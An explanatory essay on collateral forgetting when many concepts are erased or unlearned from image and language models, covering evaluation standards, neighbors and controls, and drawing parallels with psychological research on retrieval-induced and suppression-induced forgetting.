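# Collateral forgetting of neighboring concepts when many items are removed from a model

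## Removing knowledge from a model: the basic terms

Collateral forgetting happens when removing knowledge from a trained AI model also makes the model lose something the developer meant to keep. For example, a company might have to stop its image generator from drawing a hundred famous people who object, while keeping its ability to draw everyone else. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests this task on 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, draws well enough for an automatic detector to recognize. It puts 100 on a list to erase, including Bill Clinton, and 100 on a list to keep, including Bill Murray. Collateral forgetting has occurred if Murray's portraits get worse after Clinton and the other 99 are erased.

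The company has other options, but they are worse. A filter on the finished pictures works only if users cannot access the model's code and switch the filter off. Retraining the generator without any pictures of the hundred people would be cleaner, but Lu and colleagues estimate that retraining Stable Diffusion would take more than 150,000 hours, or about 17 years, on a single A100, a data-center chip. So developers usually try to change the model they already have.

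### Weights, training and representations

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to compute an output. GPT-2 XL, a small language model by today's standards, has 1.5 billion weights. Training sets their values. A program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right one (an error called the loss), shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. No one assigns particular weights to Bill Murray, and the same weights help draw Murray, Clinton and many other things, so one of them can't simply be deleted like a file.

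On the way from input to output the model computes intermediate lists of numbers. Such a list is a representation of the input, and mathematically it is a vector, an arrow with a direction and a length. Inputs that the model handles alike tend to get arrows that point the same way, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose Clinton's representation is (3, 4), Murray's is (4, 3) and a lighthouse's is (4, −3). Each arrow has length 5. Clinton and Murray have a similarity of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Clinton and the lighthouse have a similarity of (12 − 12)/25 = 0, which means their arrows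 are at a right angle. The lengths of the arrows don't affect the result, so (6, 8) has a similarity of exactly 1 with (3, 4). *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026), a study of image classifiers, uses this measure to rank the remaining images by how close they are to the deleted ones.

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which add information from earlier tokens and from the layers' own weights. The model then uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. For example, the GPT models examined in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) continue "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle".

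A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, while vectors representing the words of the prompt guide each step. In a portrait, the early steps produce a vague outline that could be anyone, and later steps add the details that make the person identifiable.

### Erasing, editing and unlearning

Developers remove knowledge in three ways, which differ in what they change and in what counts as success.

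Concept erasure changes an image generator so that it no longer depicts a given concept. The generator still has to draw something when a prompt names that concept, and most methods handle this by redirection. *SELECT* (2025) describes erasure as pulling the unwanted concept toward an "anchor", another concept whose pictures may appear in its place. The anchor might be a generic person for Clinton or an empty sky for an airplane. Lu and colleagues ask that the erased concept not appear when a prompt names it or uses a synonym, and that unrelated prompts give the same range of pictures as before.

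Knowledge editing changes a language model's weights so that it gives a different answer about a given fact. In the standard example, from Meng and colleagues, the edit makes the model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle. The edited model should also answer "Paris" when someone rephrases the question, and its answers about the locations of all other landmarks should stay the same.

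Unlearning is further training that aims to remove the influence of particular training examples (one person's records, for instance) or of a whole body of knowledge, such as hazardous biology. It supplies no replacement fact. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the two conditions in a form that shows the difference clearly. Let $f_0$ be the original model, $f$ the changed one, $y$ the old answer to a question $x$ and $y^*$ the new one.

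$$\text{Editing: } f(x)=\begin{cases}y^* & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope}\\ f_0(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \text{Unlearning: } f(x)\begin{cases}\neq y & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope}\\ = f_0(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An edit succeeds only if the model gives a specific new answer. Unlearning requires only that the model stop giving the old one, so gibberish would satisfy the condition as written. Li and colleagues want the model to respond with an "I don't know" that fits the question, and they point out that an editing method can produce this if the developer makes "I don't know" the new answer. The same software can therefore serve both purposes, even though unlearning, unlike editing, is meant to leave the model without an answer.

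There is a live dispute over the word "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that making a model refuse, or making an answer less likely, does not deserve the name. They reserve it for a precise guarantee. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part of it to remove. Then

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D,F)),\ \mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Train}(D\setminus F))\big)\le\tau$$

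Here $\Theta_D$ is the model trained on everything, and $D\setminus F$ is the data without $F$. The symbol $\mathcal{L}$ stands for a probability distribution over models, which the definition needs because two training runs with different random starts never end in quite the same weights. The definition requires the changed model to be no further than $\tau$ from a model that never had $F$. Most attempts to remove dangerous knowledge offer no such guarantee, and Yoon and colleagues would call them suppression. That distinction is reasonable, since a model that no longer prints an answer may still contain it. But "unlearning" is now commonly used for both, so readers have to check which meaning a claim of successful unlearning uses.

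### Targets, neighbors and controls

A target is a concept, fact or set of examples that the developer wants to remove. A neighbor is an item the developer wants to keep that is close to a target in meaning or in the model's representations. A control is an item unrelated to any target. For example, if Clinton is the target, Murray is a neighbor and a lighthouse is a control.

Controls matter because a removal can make a model worse at everything. If the portraits of Murray and the pictures of lighthouses deteriorate by the same amount, the damage is general and not due to Murray's closeness to Clinton. Lu and colleagues check for general damage by also generating pictures for 30,000 captions of ordinary scenes.

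Closeness comes in degrees. Amanda Seyfried is also on the list to keep. She shares a profession with Murray and fame with Clinton, but no first name with either, so on most measures she is a more distant neighbor of Clinton than Murray is. Where to draw the line between neighbors and the rest is a choice. In one of its setups, *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) counts the closest 10% of the kept examples as "adjacent" and everything else as "remote". A neighbor can also be a different kind of concept from the target. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) single out the broader concept that all the targets belong to. For celebrities that concept is "person", so a company that erases a hundred of them should check that the generator can still draw a person. When the target is a field of knowledge, the neighbors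 are harmless questions on its edge. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) take a model from which they have removed hazardous biology and ask it what pigment makes plants green, prefacing the question with a mention of biosecurity.

The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is the data to keep. In the textbook setting, the two together make up all the training data. In practice, developers removing knowledge from a large language model often have no access to its training data, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the forget set may not even have been part of that data. The retain set is then only a sample of what the model should keep, and the knowledge most at risk may lie outside that sample.

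Applying these terms requires knowing where the target ends, which is often unclear. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France. It is unclear whether that model may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Similarly, a request to forget Stephen King might cover only his biography, or also his novels, quotations from them and the film adaptations. Someone has to decide, because losing knowledge of the films is a success if they were part of the target and collateral forgetting otherwise. A developer who sets the boundary only after seeing the results can make almost any removal look precise.

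### Removing many targets

A hundred targets can be removed jointly or sequentially. In joint removal, a single change to the weights must remove all hundred. Sequential removal takes out one target at a time, and each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, so the hundredth removal works on a model that has already been changed ninety-nine times.

Some methods remove targets partly separately and partly together. Lu and colleagues train a small add-on for each celebrity, starting from the same model each time, then merge all hundred add-ons into the weights at once. Tu and colleagues share one add-on among related targets, such as several species of bird.

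If removal requests arrive one at a time, a company will end up doing sequential removal unless it keeps the original model and restarts from it with a longer list each time.

### Two standards for damage

Researchers can judge the damage from a removal by comparing the changed model with either of two others. The first is the original model, because whatever the developer meant to keep should work as well as it did before. The second is the retrained reference, a model trained from the start without the forget set, which shows what the model would have been like if the removed data had never existed.

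These standards can conflict. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on all of English Wikipedia and another on everything except the articles that a classifier had labeled as biology, 3.7% of the text. The model trained without biology was worse on average at predicting articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, although no articles on those subjects had been removed. It had even trained on them slightly more, because both models trained for the same number of steps. Shilov and colleagues had expected it to do worse on these subjects, presumably because a model learns some chemistry and medicine from biology articles.

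Suppose that a developer uses unlearning to remove biology from the model trained on everything, and the result is exactly as weak on medicine as the model retrained without biology. The unlearned model is damaged compared with the original, but it matches the retrained reference on medicine, whereas a model that kept all its medical knowledge would differ from that reference. Dolgova and Stich use the retrained reference as their standard and count a loss as collateral forgetting only if retraining would have avoided it.

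The right standard depends on why the data must be removed. If the law requires deleting someone's records, the retrained reference is the natural standard, since the duty is only to undo the use of those records. If a developer removes hazardous biology in order to release a useful model, that standard seems too lenient, because a doctor who uses the model still gets worse answers even if the loss was unavoidable. The original model is the better standard in that case, though comparing against it doesn't separate the losses that a better method would have prevented from the unavoidable ones.

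Removing examples and removing a concept also call for different references. Dolgova and Stich delete half of the images of couches from a collection with a hundred classes. A model retrained on the remaining images still recognizes 47% of the deleted couches because it has learned about couches from the other half, so a model from which those images were correctly removed should do about as well. If the aim were to remove the concept of a couch, the reference would be a model trained without any couches. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of examples "untraining" and the removal of a whole concept "unlearning". The remaining couches are the closest neighbors of the deleted images in untraining, but are themselves targets in unlearning. The celebrity company needs to remove the concept, since removing a hundred photographs of Clinton would achieve little if thousands remained.

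Whether an unlearned model is compared with a retrained model or with the original often depends on how much compute retraining takes. Dolgova and Stich can retrain their small classifier in 26 minutes. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that TOFU and MUSE, two test collections for unlearning in language models, come with a retrained model. Work on large image generators mostly compares with the original, because retraining one would take 150,000 chip hours, too many for checking a concept such as Bill Murray.

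### Three questions about the damage

The damage is concentrated on neighbors only if the model's knowledge of Murray is harmed more than its knowledge of the lighthouse, by whichever standard is used. The section "How to test whether neighboring concepts were harmed" covers how to measure this fairly.

Collateral loss may grow faster than the number of items removed. Let $L(n)$ be the average loss on a fixed set of kept items after $n$ removals. If the effects of removals simply add up, $L(100)$ is ten times $L(10)$. If $L(100)$ is larger than that, the removals make each other's effects worse, and scaling up the results of a trial with ten celebrities will underestimate the loss from removing a hundred. The set of kept items has to stay the same throughout, as it does when Lu and colleagues erase 1, 5, 10 and then 100 celebrities and test the same hundred others each time. The curve has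 to flatten eventually, because a portrait that nobody can recognize cannot become less recognizable, so a flat curve at that limit does not show that removals are safe.

Collateral forgetting may not be permanent. A generator that fails to draw Murray may have lost the knowledge it needs, or it may still have that knowledge and fail only with that prompt. Psychologists face the same question when people have practiced recalling related items or tried to keep a memory out of mind, and they test the memory with a cue that wasn't used in the practice. Researchers can test a model in the same way with a new prompt. They can also train it a little further and check whether it relearns Murray faster than it learns someone new. With sequential removal, the result may change over time because each later step alters the weights again. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) recommends rechecking a removed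 fact after every subsequent edit, and it makes sense to recheck neighboring concepts too.

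## What people forget when they practice recalling related items

Psychologists have measured a loss in people that looks much like collateral forgetting, but it comes from practicing recall rather than from deleting a memory or trying to forget one. Someone who practices recalling "orange" from a list of fruits gets better at it, but later has more trouble recalling that "banana" was on the list too. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) called this retrieval-induced forgetting in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*. Practice strengthens the recalled items and makes it harder to recall their rivals, the other items that the same cue brings to mind.

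### The original experiment

Anderson and colleagues gave 36 students a booklet with one word pair per page, such as "Fruit Orange", and five seconds to study each. The pairs covered eight categories of six words each, mixed so that the fruits did not come in a row. The students then practiced half the words from half the categories by completing cues such as "Fruit Or___" from memory, three times for each word, at growing intervals. After 20 minutes of unrelated reasoning problems, they took a surprise test in which they saw each category name and had 30 seconds to write down every member they remembered.

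If a student practices orange but not banana, and practices no trees, then orange is a practiced item, banana is a rival, and hickory is a baseline item, which serves as a control. The student saw banana and hickory equally often and practiced neither, so ordinary forgetting should affect them equally, and any extra loss for banana must come from practicing other fruits. Anderson and colleagues also rotated the words through the three roles across students so that easy words would not be concentrated in one role.

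On the final test, the students recalled 73.6% of the practiced items, 48.4% of the baseline items and 37.5% of the rivals. Practicing the other members of a category had lowered recall of the rivals by 10.9 percentage points, more than a fifth of the baseline rate.

Some of that loss may have arisen during the test. The students tended to write down the practiced words first, and recalling one word can interfere with recalling the next. In a second experiment, with 48 students, Anderson and colleagues therefore controlled the order by asking for one word at a time, giving its category and first two letters. Among common words, students recalled 77.8% of rivals that came up before any practiced word, against 85.4% of baseline items in the same position. That 7.6-point gap must have arisen during the practice phase. When the rivals came up after the practiced words, recall was 71.5%, which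 is 13.9 points below the baseline items that came up first, so test order accounted for nearly half of this larger gap.

### Size and reliability

Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval*, pooled 759 estimates of the effect from 143 papers. They concluded that the results varied with how experimenters measured the forgetting, and they treated whether a study controlled the test order as one of the most important differences between studies.

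Published papers can still overstate an effect, because failed replications often go unpublished. Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014), in *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting*, repeated the original experiment with larger samples and an analysis plan fixed beforehand. They used only common words, for which the original effect was largest. Among 72 students, recall was 41% for rivals and 45% for baseline items. Among 140 people recruited online, the figures were 42% and 50%. Dividing each difference by its spread gives standardized effects of 0.31 and 0.38, usually considered small to medium.

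Both replications succeeded, but the loss was 4 points in one and 8 in the other, compared with almost 16 points for common words in the original experiment. Rowland and colleagues changed some details, such as the number of categories, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, 4 to 8 points is probably the better estimate.

The effect is also fragile. Rowland and colleagues list studies that failed to find it when the test came a day later, when people had to answer fast, and when the experimenter had put them in a bad mood or under stress. But Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) found that it can last a week, though it disappears if people see the unpracticed items again from time to time during the practice phase.

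### Strong rivals lose the most

An obvious explanation is that the practiced words crowd out the others. Many models of memory express this as a ratio. The chance of recalling an item is the strength of its link to the cue, divided by the total strength of everything linked to that cue:

$$P(\text{banana}\mid\text{fruit})=\frac{s_{\text{banana}}}{\sum_j s_j}$$

If a list has six common fruits, each with a link of strength 4, and practice adds 1 to the strength of three links, the share of an unpracticed fruit such as banana falls from 4/24 to 4/27, a loss of 11%. If the six fruits are obscure, with links of strength 1, the same practice lowers an unpracticed fruit's share from 1/6 to 1/9, a loss of 33%. If crowding out alone caused the forgetting, practice should therefore impair recall of unpracticed items more when they are obscure than when they are common.

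Anderson and colleagues found the opposite. Half of their categories contained common words and half contained obscure ones. In the first experiment, recall of common words was 56.0% at baseline and 40.3% for rivals, while recall of obscure words was 41.0% at baseline and 34.7% for rivals. In the second experiment, recall of common rivals fell by 8 points and recall of obscure rivals did not fall.

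Their third experiment separated the effect of the rival's strength from that of the practiced word's strength. It had 64 students in four groups, two of which studied categories that mixed common and obscure members. The table gives recall of rivals minus recall of matching baseline items, in percentage points.

| | Common rivals | Obscure rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Students practiced common words | −9.4 | +3.7 |
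| Students practiced obscure words | −9.5 | +8.8 |

Recall of common rivals fell by about 9 points whichever kind of word the students practiced. Recall of obscure rivals did not fall and may have risen slightly, though the rise was statistically borderline and each group had only 16 people. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people trying to complete "Fruit Or___" also think of banana and have to suppress it, while guava rarely comes to mind and so doesn't need to be suppressed.

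The second and third experiments showed no reliable loss when common and obscure rivals were averaged together, so anyone who had looked only at the average would have concluded that practice did no harm.

### Recalling does more damage than rereading

Some experiments suggest that strengthening "orange" is not enough to make people forget "banana". Murayama and colleagues describe several that tested this by strengthening items without having people recall them. Ciranni and Shimamura (1999) had people reread complete pairs instead of recalling the missing half. People later remembered the reread items about as well as recalled ones, but their memory for rival items did not get worse. In a 2000 experiment, Anderson, Bjork and Bjork showed people "orange" and asked for the category, which exercises the link between the two words without a search among fruits. Memory for the rivals again did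 not get worse. This second result is less certain, because Raaijmakers and Jakab (2012) did find forgetting after the same kind of practice.

The converse test has people search memory without finding anything. Storm, Bjork and colleagues (2006), in *Is retrieval success a necessary condition for retrieval-induced forgetting?*, included cues that had no answer, like "Fruit Wo___", and the fruits people had studied earlier still became harder to recall. Noreen and MacLeod (2015), in *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition?*, found the same effect using the same procedure with 87 students. Successful recall hadn't strengthened any competing items, so searching alone seems to be enough to cause the forgetting.

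A more recent comparison is less clear-cut. In *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, Hulbert and Anderson (2020) taught 64 students pairs such as "moss–north" and then a second partner for the same cue, "moss–damp". Half the students then practiced recalling "damp", and half reread the pair. They report that recalling "damp" made "north" harder to recall from a new cue and that rereading did not. But the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.17), and when both kinds of memory test were combined, recall of the old partners declined in both groups. A significant effect in only one group is weak evidence that the groups differ. Taken as a whole, the evidence indicates that rereading causes much less forgetting than recalling, but it does not rule out that rereading causes some.

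### Testing with an independent cue

If people who practiced recalling "orange" can no longer recall "banana" from the cue "fruit", psychologists can try an independent cue that wasn't used in the practice, such as "monkey". If that fails too, the memory of "banana" is probably impaired, rather than "orange" interfering with its recall.

Anderson and Spellman introduced this test in 1995, and Murayama and colleagues describe its design. People studied blood and tomato under "red", and radish and cracker under "food". They then practiced recalling blood from the cue "red". Radishes are also red, so searching for a red thing could bring radish to mind as a competitor, although nobody had studied it under "red". People later had more trouble recalling radish, even though the cue was "food".

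Rowland and colleagues failed to replicate a later experiment from the same 1995 paper. Their 67 students recalled 50% of the items expected to be impaired and 52% of the matching controls. The uncertainty was wide enough to include both no effect and an effect of the size that the original could plausibly have detected, so the result is little evidence either way. The ordinary effect, with the practiced category as the cue, did not appear in their experiment either.

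Hulbert and Anderson had more success. In their first experiment, 32 students tried to recall "north" from either the old cue, "moss", or a new one, "direction N___". Practicing the other word paired with "moss" lowered recall of "north" by about 17 points with the old cue and 12 with the new one, and the difference between these drops was not reliable.

Noreen and MacLeod recount a standing objection to all such tests, which is that people may not use the new cue on its own. Someone who reads "direction" might think back to the list, remember "moss", and then think of "damp" after all. Researchers can choose cues that make this less likely, but it's hard to prove that they have ruled it out.

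### Related items that escape or benefit

Practicing some items doesn't always make people forget related ones. The exceptions matter here because they involve items close to the practiced ones. Anderson and McCulloch (1999), in *Integration as a general boundary condition on retrieval-induced forgetting*, examined how connecting the items on a list while studying them can prevent the forgetting. Connections people already have can also prevent it. In four experiments, Goodmon and Anderson (2011), in *Semantic integration as a boundary condition on inhibitory processes in episodic retrieval*, found robust forgetting when there were few associations between the practiced and unpracticed words, and none when there were many. The protection did not depend on people using the associations deliberately.

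Practice can even improve recall of related items. In an experiment by Chan and colleagues (2006), which Rowland and colleagues summarize, people read a passage about toucans and then answered questions on part of it. On a later test, they did better on new, related questions than people who had instead reread the first set of questions with their answers. The facts in a passage are connected, unlike the items in a list of fruits, so recalling one can lead to recalling another.

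Similarity has mixed effects for much the same reason. Hulbert and Anderson report that Anderson, Green and McCulloch (2000) encouraged some people to look for what the practiced items and their rivals had in common, and led others to notice what was unique about the rivals. The second group forgot significantly more of the rivals. One possible explanation treats a memory as a bundle of features. Recalling an orange also strengthens the features it shares with a tangerine, which may make up for the harm to the tangerine's other features.

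Items that answer the same cue as the practiced ones but have few other ties to them are at risk of being forgotten. Unrelated items are safe because they never come up during practice, and items with many ties to the practiced ones may be safe too, so harm does not simply increase with closeness. Rowland and colleagues warn that this makes results hard to predict for a given set of materials. Their concern is justified, because a researcher who finds no forgetting can always say afterwards that the items must have been well integrated.

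Earlier work by Kliegl and Bäuml showed that if people first recall everything on a list once, later practice on only some of it does not make them forget the rest. An extra round of study does not give this protection. But the students in Hulbert and Anderson's experiments had recalled each old partner individually before learning the new one, and they still forgot. Hulbert and Anderson think that recalling a whole category freely may help because it links the category's members together, which would be another case of integration.

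### More repetitions, more items, and facts

The experiments provide less evidence about how the loss grows with practice than about whether it occurs. Hulbert and Anderson had students practice a new partner 0, 1, 6 or 12 times. Recall of the new partner rose from 41% with one attempt to 84% with six and 90% with twelve. Recall of the old partner fell after a single attempt, and neither 6 nor 12 attempts lowered it detectably further. With 32 people, a modest further drop could have gone unnoticed, but most of the loss evidently came early.

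*The Role of Inhibitory Control in Forgetting Semantic Knowledge* (Johnson and Anderson, 2004) varied the number of different items people recalled, rather than how often they recalled the same one, and used general knowledge instead of a newly learned list. Given a word with two meanings, or a category, people produced none, one, four or eight related items. For example, someone might list words to do with money for the cue "bank". A seemingly unrelated free-association test then checked whether an unpracticed concept, such as a river, still came to mind. In both experiments, producing items suppressed the competing concept, and the effect extended to independent cues. This shows that recall can impair knowledge people have had for years, but it does not establish that recalling eight items does more harm than recalling one.

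Nothing in these experiments approaches a hundred items. The students in the original experiment practiced twelve words.

The effect extends well beyond word lists. Murayama and colleagues cite demonstrations with factual statements, text passages, arithmetic facts and people's memories of their own lives. Nair and Reddy (2026), in *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, point to studies of eyewitnesses in which answering questions about some details of a crime impaired recall of other details. They caution that a court might wrongly attribute the missing details to poor attention rather than to the earlier questioning.

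### Inhibition, blocking or a change of context

Three explanations compete, and they disagree about what has happened to the banana.

The inhibition account holds that searching for the orange also activates the banana, which the brain then suppresses. Storm and Levy (2012), in *A progress report on the inhibitory account of retrieval-induced forgetting*, describe this as a process that resolves competition during recall. The suppression outlasts the search, so the banana is harder to recall whatever the cue. Most of the findings above fit this account well: strong competitors are forgotten more, rereading causes little forgetting, an unsuccessful search is enough to cause it, and independent cues reveal a loss. Hulbert and Anderson also cite work on rodents in which temporarily disabling the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in control, abolished the effect. Nair and Reddy describe an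 experiment in people that put competing memories in opposite halves of the brain. During recall, certain brain rhythms that researchers associate with inhibition grew stronger over the half that held the competing memory, and the increase predicted how much people forgot. Those rhythms can have other causes, though, so they don't prove inhibition.

On the blocking account, the memory of the banana is unharmed, but the orange has become such a strong answer to "fruit" that it keeps coming to mind first. The effect of test order in the 1994 experiments supports this account, as does older work in which people learn two partners for one cue. Kliegl and Bäuml (2021), in *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, cite several such studies in which the more people studied the new partner, the worse they recalled the old one, though not every study has found this.

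If stronger practiced items block their rivals, people should forget the rivals most where practice worked best. Experiments did not show this correlation, and for years that was the main argument against blocking. Raaijmakers (2016) showed that this argument fails. He simulated 10,000 experiments with a memory model that contains competition but no inhibition, as the Psychonomic Society's *Is iron stronger than copper?* recounts. The simulated subjects recalled 54% of rivals and 64% of baseline items, so the effect appeared, but the correlation was close to zero. A test records only whether someone recalled an item, and this coarse measure hides the relationship even when it exists. Blocking still does not easily explain the forgetting that follows fruitless searches, which strengthen no competing answer, or the forgetting found with independent cues, if they really are independent.

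The context account attributes the forgetting to how people search their memory at the final test. It treats studying the list and practicing as separate episodes. When the cue is "fruit", people think back to the practice session, which is more recent but didn't include the banana. When the cue is "tree", they can only think back to the original list, where they find the hickory. Proponents tested this by showing people one video clip, such as a park, while they studied the fruits and a different one, such as a windmill, while they practiced. Replaying the study clip at the final test removed the forgetting, but replaying the practice clip did not. That is hard to explain if practice has weakened the memory itself. Proponents also reported that rereading causes forgetting if something shifts people's mental context beforehand, but Buchli, Storm and Bjork (2015), in *Explaining retrieval-induced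 forgetting*, found that such a shift was not enough.

More than one of these processes may well be involved. Murayama and colleagues judged that the results largely favored inhibition but included some that challenge it, and Nair and Reddy still describe the mechanism as debated. If blocking or context causes the forgetting, a better cue should fully restore recall of the banana, whereas if inhibition causes it, the memory is weaker whichever cue someone uses.

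### How learning could weaken a rival

"Suppression" can sound like a little supervisor in the head, but a network can produce it through ordinary learning. Oram and MacLeod (2001), in *Remembering to forget*, built a small network with 20 input nodes for items, two more for the sets that the items belonged to, and ten memory nodes. Each connection changes according to

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\alpha\,(a_i-w_{ij})\,T_j$$

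where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to memory node $j$, $a_i$ is the activity of the input, $T_j$ is the recent activity of the memory node, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Practicing the orange activates memory nodes that also serve the banana. The banana's own input is silent, so $a_i=0$ and its weight changes by $-\alpha w_{ij}T_j$. In other words it shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step. With Oram and MacLeod's learning rate of 0.01, and $T_j$ held at 1 for simplicity, 10 steps leave 90% of the weight and 100 steps leave 37%. Items in the other set keep their strength, because their memory nodes stay quiet.

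This network also shows how an experiment can miss the damage. When Oram and MacLeod made the two sets overlap, practice weakened the baseline items as well as the rivals, so the gap between them, the usual measure of retrieval-induced forgetting, nearly disappeared. Experiments with people also found no significant gap when the sets overlapped. Control items therefore need to be unrelated enough to the practiced items that practice doesn't weaken them too.

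The network doesn't fit all the findings. It implies that harm keeps growing with practice, which Hulbert and Anderson did not see. Shrinkage by a fixed fraction should also hurt obscure rivals.

The model in *A neural network model of retrieval-induced forgetting* (Norman, Newman and Detre, 2007) deals with obscure rivals better. It builds on a learning rule from *How inhibitory oscillations can train neural networks and punish competitors* (Norman, Newman and colleagues, 2006). A memory is a pattern of active units, and inhibition across the whole network lets only the most strongly driven units stay on. Inhibition rises and falls in a regular rhythm. At its normal level, the units of the orange are on. When inhibition rises, the weakest of them drop out, which shows where the memory needs support, and the learning rule strengthens their connections. When inhibition falls below normal,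 extra units belonging to rivals come on, and the rule weakens their connections.

How a rival changes therefore depends on how active it gets. A guava that stays off even when the brake is loose doesn't change, while a banana that comes on only when the brake is loose gets weaker. A rival active enough to be on at the normal setting gets stronger, because the rule handles it as part of the memory being recalled. As a rival's activity increases, the change in its strength goes from zero to negative to positive.

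That curve accounts for many of the findings. Obscure rivals aren't forgotten because they never become active. Rereading causes little forgetting because seeing the whole word "orange" activates its units so strongly that rivals stay inactive even when inhibition is low. Forgetting can also appear with independent cues because the rule weakens the connections among the banana's own units, which every cue for the banana depends on. Tightly integrated items, like the facts about toucans, could fall on the rising part of the curve. The model also doesn't require a separate control process to pick out rivals. Murayama and colleagues note that the weakening can happen locally in the medial temporal lobe, a region essential for memory, although control from elsewhere may help with selection.

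A curve that dips and then rises can fit harm, benefit or no change, so explaining a result after the fact is a weak test of the model. A stronger test is possible only when someone measures how active a competing item is during practice and uses that to predict how its memory will change. The recordings that Nair and Reddy review provide part of this evidence, since signs of competition during practice predicted later forgetting. To confirm the full curve, researchers would also have to show that the most active competitors become stronger.

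## What people forget when they try to suppress a memory

Unlike the fruit experiments, some studies ask people to keep a particular memory out of mind, which is closer to what a developer does to a target in a model. If people later have more trouble recalling that memory, psychologists call the loss suppression-induced forgetting. The effect is small, and some laboratories have not found it. Similar experiments have also found that people unintentionally forget unrelated things they saw while suppressing a memory.

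### The think/no-think task

Anderson and Green introduced the think/no-think task in 2001. They adapted it from tests in which people must stop themselves from making a movement (Nardo and Anderson, 2024, *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*).

Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026), in *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later Recall*, used a typical version of the task. Their 80 participants learned 30 pairs of unrelated words, such as "procedure" and "cardboard", until they could supply the second word of at least 24 pairs when given the first. Then 20 of the first words appeared ten times each, for four seconds at a time. People had to say the partner aloud if the word was green and keep the partner from coming to mind if it was red. The other ten pairs did not appear in this phase and served as the baseline. At the end, all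 30 first words appeared in white, and people tried to recall every partner, including those they had been suppressing.

Noreen and MacLeod gave the task to 87 students, who recalled 92% of the words they had practiced, 83% of the baseline words and 75% of the suppressed words. Suppression lowered recall by 8 points relative to the baseline, which is about half of the 17-point gap between practiced and suppressed words. The rest of the gap comes from practice.

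Many studies add a second test with an independent cue to check whether the memory itself is impaired. For example, someone who learned "ordeal–roach" and then suppressed "roach" has to complete "insect r___".

People might also hold back answers because they think the experimenter wants them to forget. Anderson and Green offered money for each correct answer, but the forgetting persisted.

### How good is the evidence?

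The evidence that suppressing a memory makes people forget it, known as suppression-induced forgetting, is far from solid, but it is better than the evidence that suppressing a thought makes it come back. Many people believe in this rebound, largely because of experiments in which people tried not to think of a white bear and then reported thinking of it more often afterwards. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, points out that many studies have not found the rebound, and that in one meta-analysis it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for a bias toward publishing striking results from small studies.

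Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders*, pooled 25 studies that compared healthy people with people who had a psychological disorder or scored high on a related trait. The average standardized effect in healthy people was 0.28. Anxious people recalled suppressed items slightly better than baseline items, and depressed people showed no clear effect either way. The results also depended heavily on what the experimenter had told people to do:

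| Instructions | Healthy people | People with anxiety, depression or related traits |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the memory directly | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Think of something else | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| No method specified | −0.02 | −0.13 |

Only the first two figures for healthy people differ reliably from zero. Nardo and Anderson call the 0.66 large in their guide, but it is the best case. It also comes from comparing different studies, so the laboratories that gave precise instructions may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they checked that people followed the instructions.

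Clark, Todorovic and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, collected far more data, 500 effects from 120 studies. They estimated a standardized effect between 0.20 and 0.40, or about 6 percentage points of recall with the original cue. Results varied greatly between studies.

Failures to reproduce the original result go back almost to the beginning. Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues (2006) tried three times without success in *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*. The most informative failure is *Suppression-induced forgetting* (2023). Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues fixed their plan in advance and tested 150 healthy people online with an experimenter present. The effect was 0.03 with the original cue and 0.06 with an independent one. The upper limits of the confidence intervals were only 0.20 and 0.24, so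 even the average effect of 0.28 does not fit these data well.

The online setting may be to blame. Wiechert also took part in a follow-up with undergraduates, *Two replications of Wiechert et al.'s (2023) online Think/No-Think study* (Wessel, Lehmann and Wiechert, 2024). Nardo and Anderson report that it found robust forgetting with the same procedure in the laboratory, whereas Niczyporuk lists it among the failures. They may have different replications in mind, since the paper covers two. In a master's thesis from the same university, *Replicating the Suppression-Induced Forgetting Effect in Online and In-Person Settings*, Herholz (2024) tested 54 students online and 54 in person and found significant forgetting only in person. But a group of 54 would miss an effect of 0.28 about half the time, so that difference could easily be chance. Other researchers have found the effect online.

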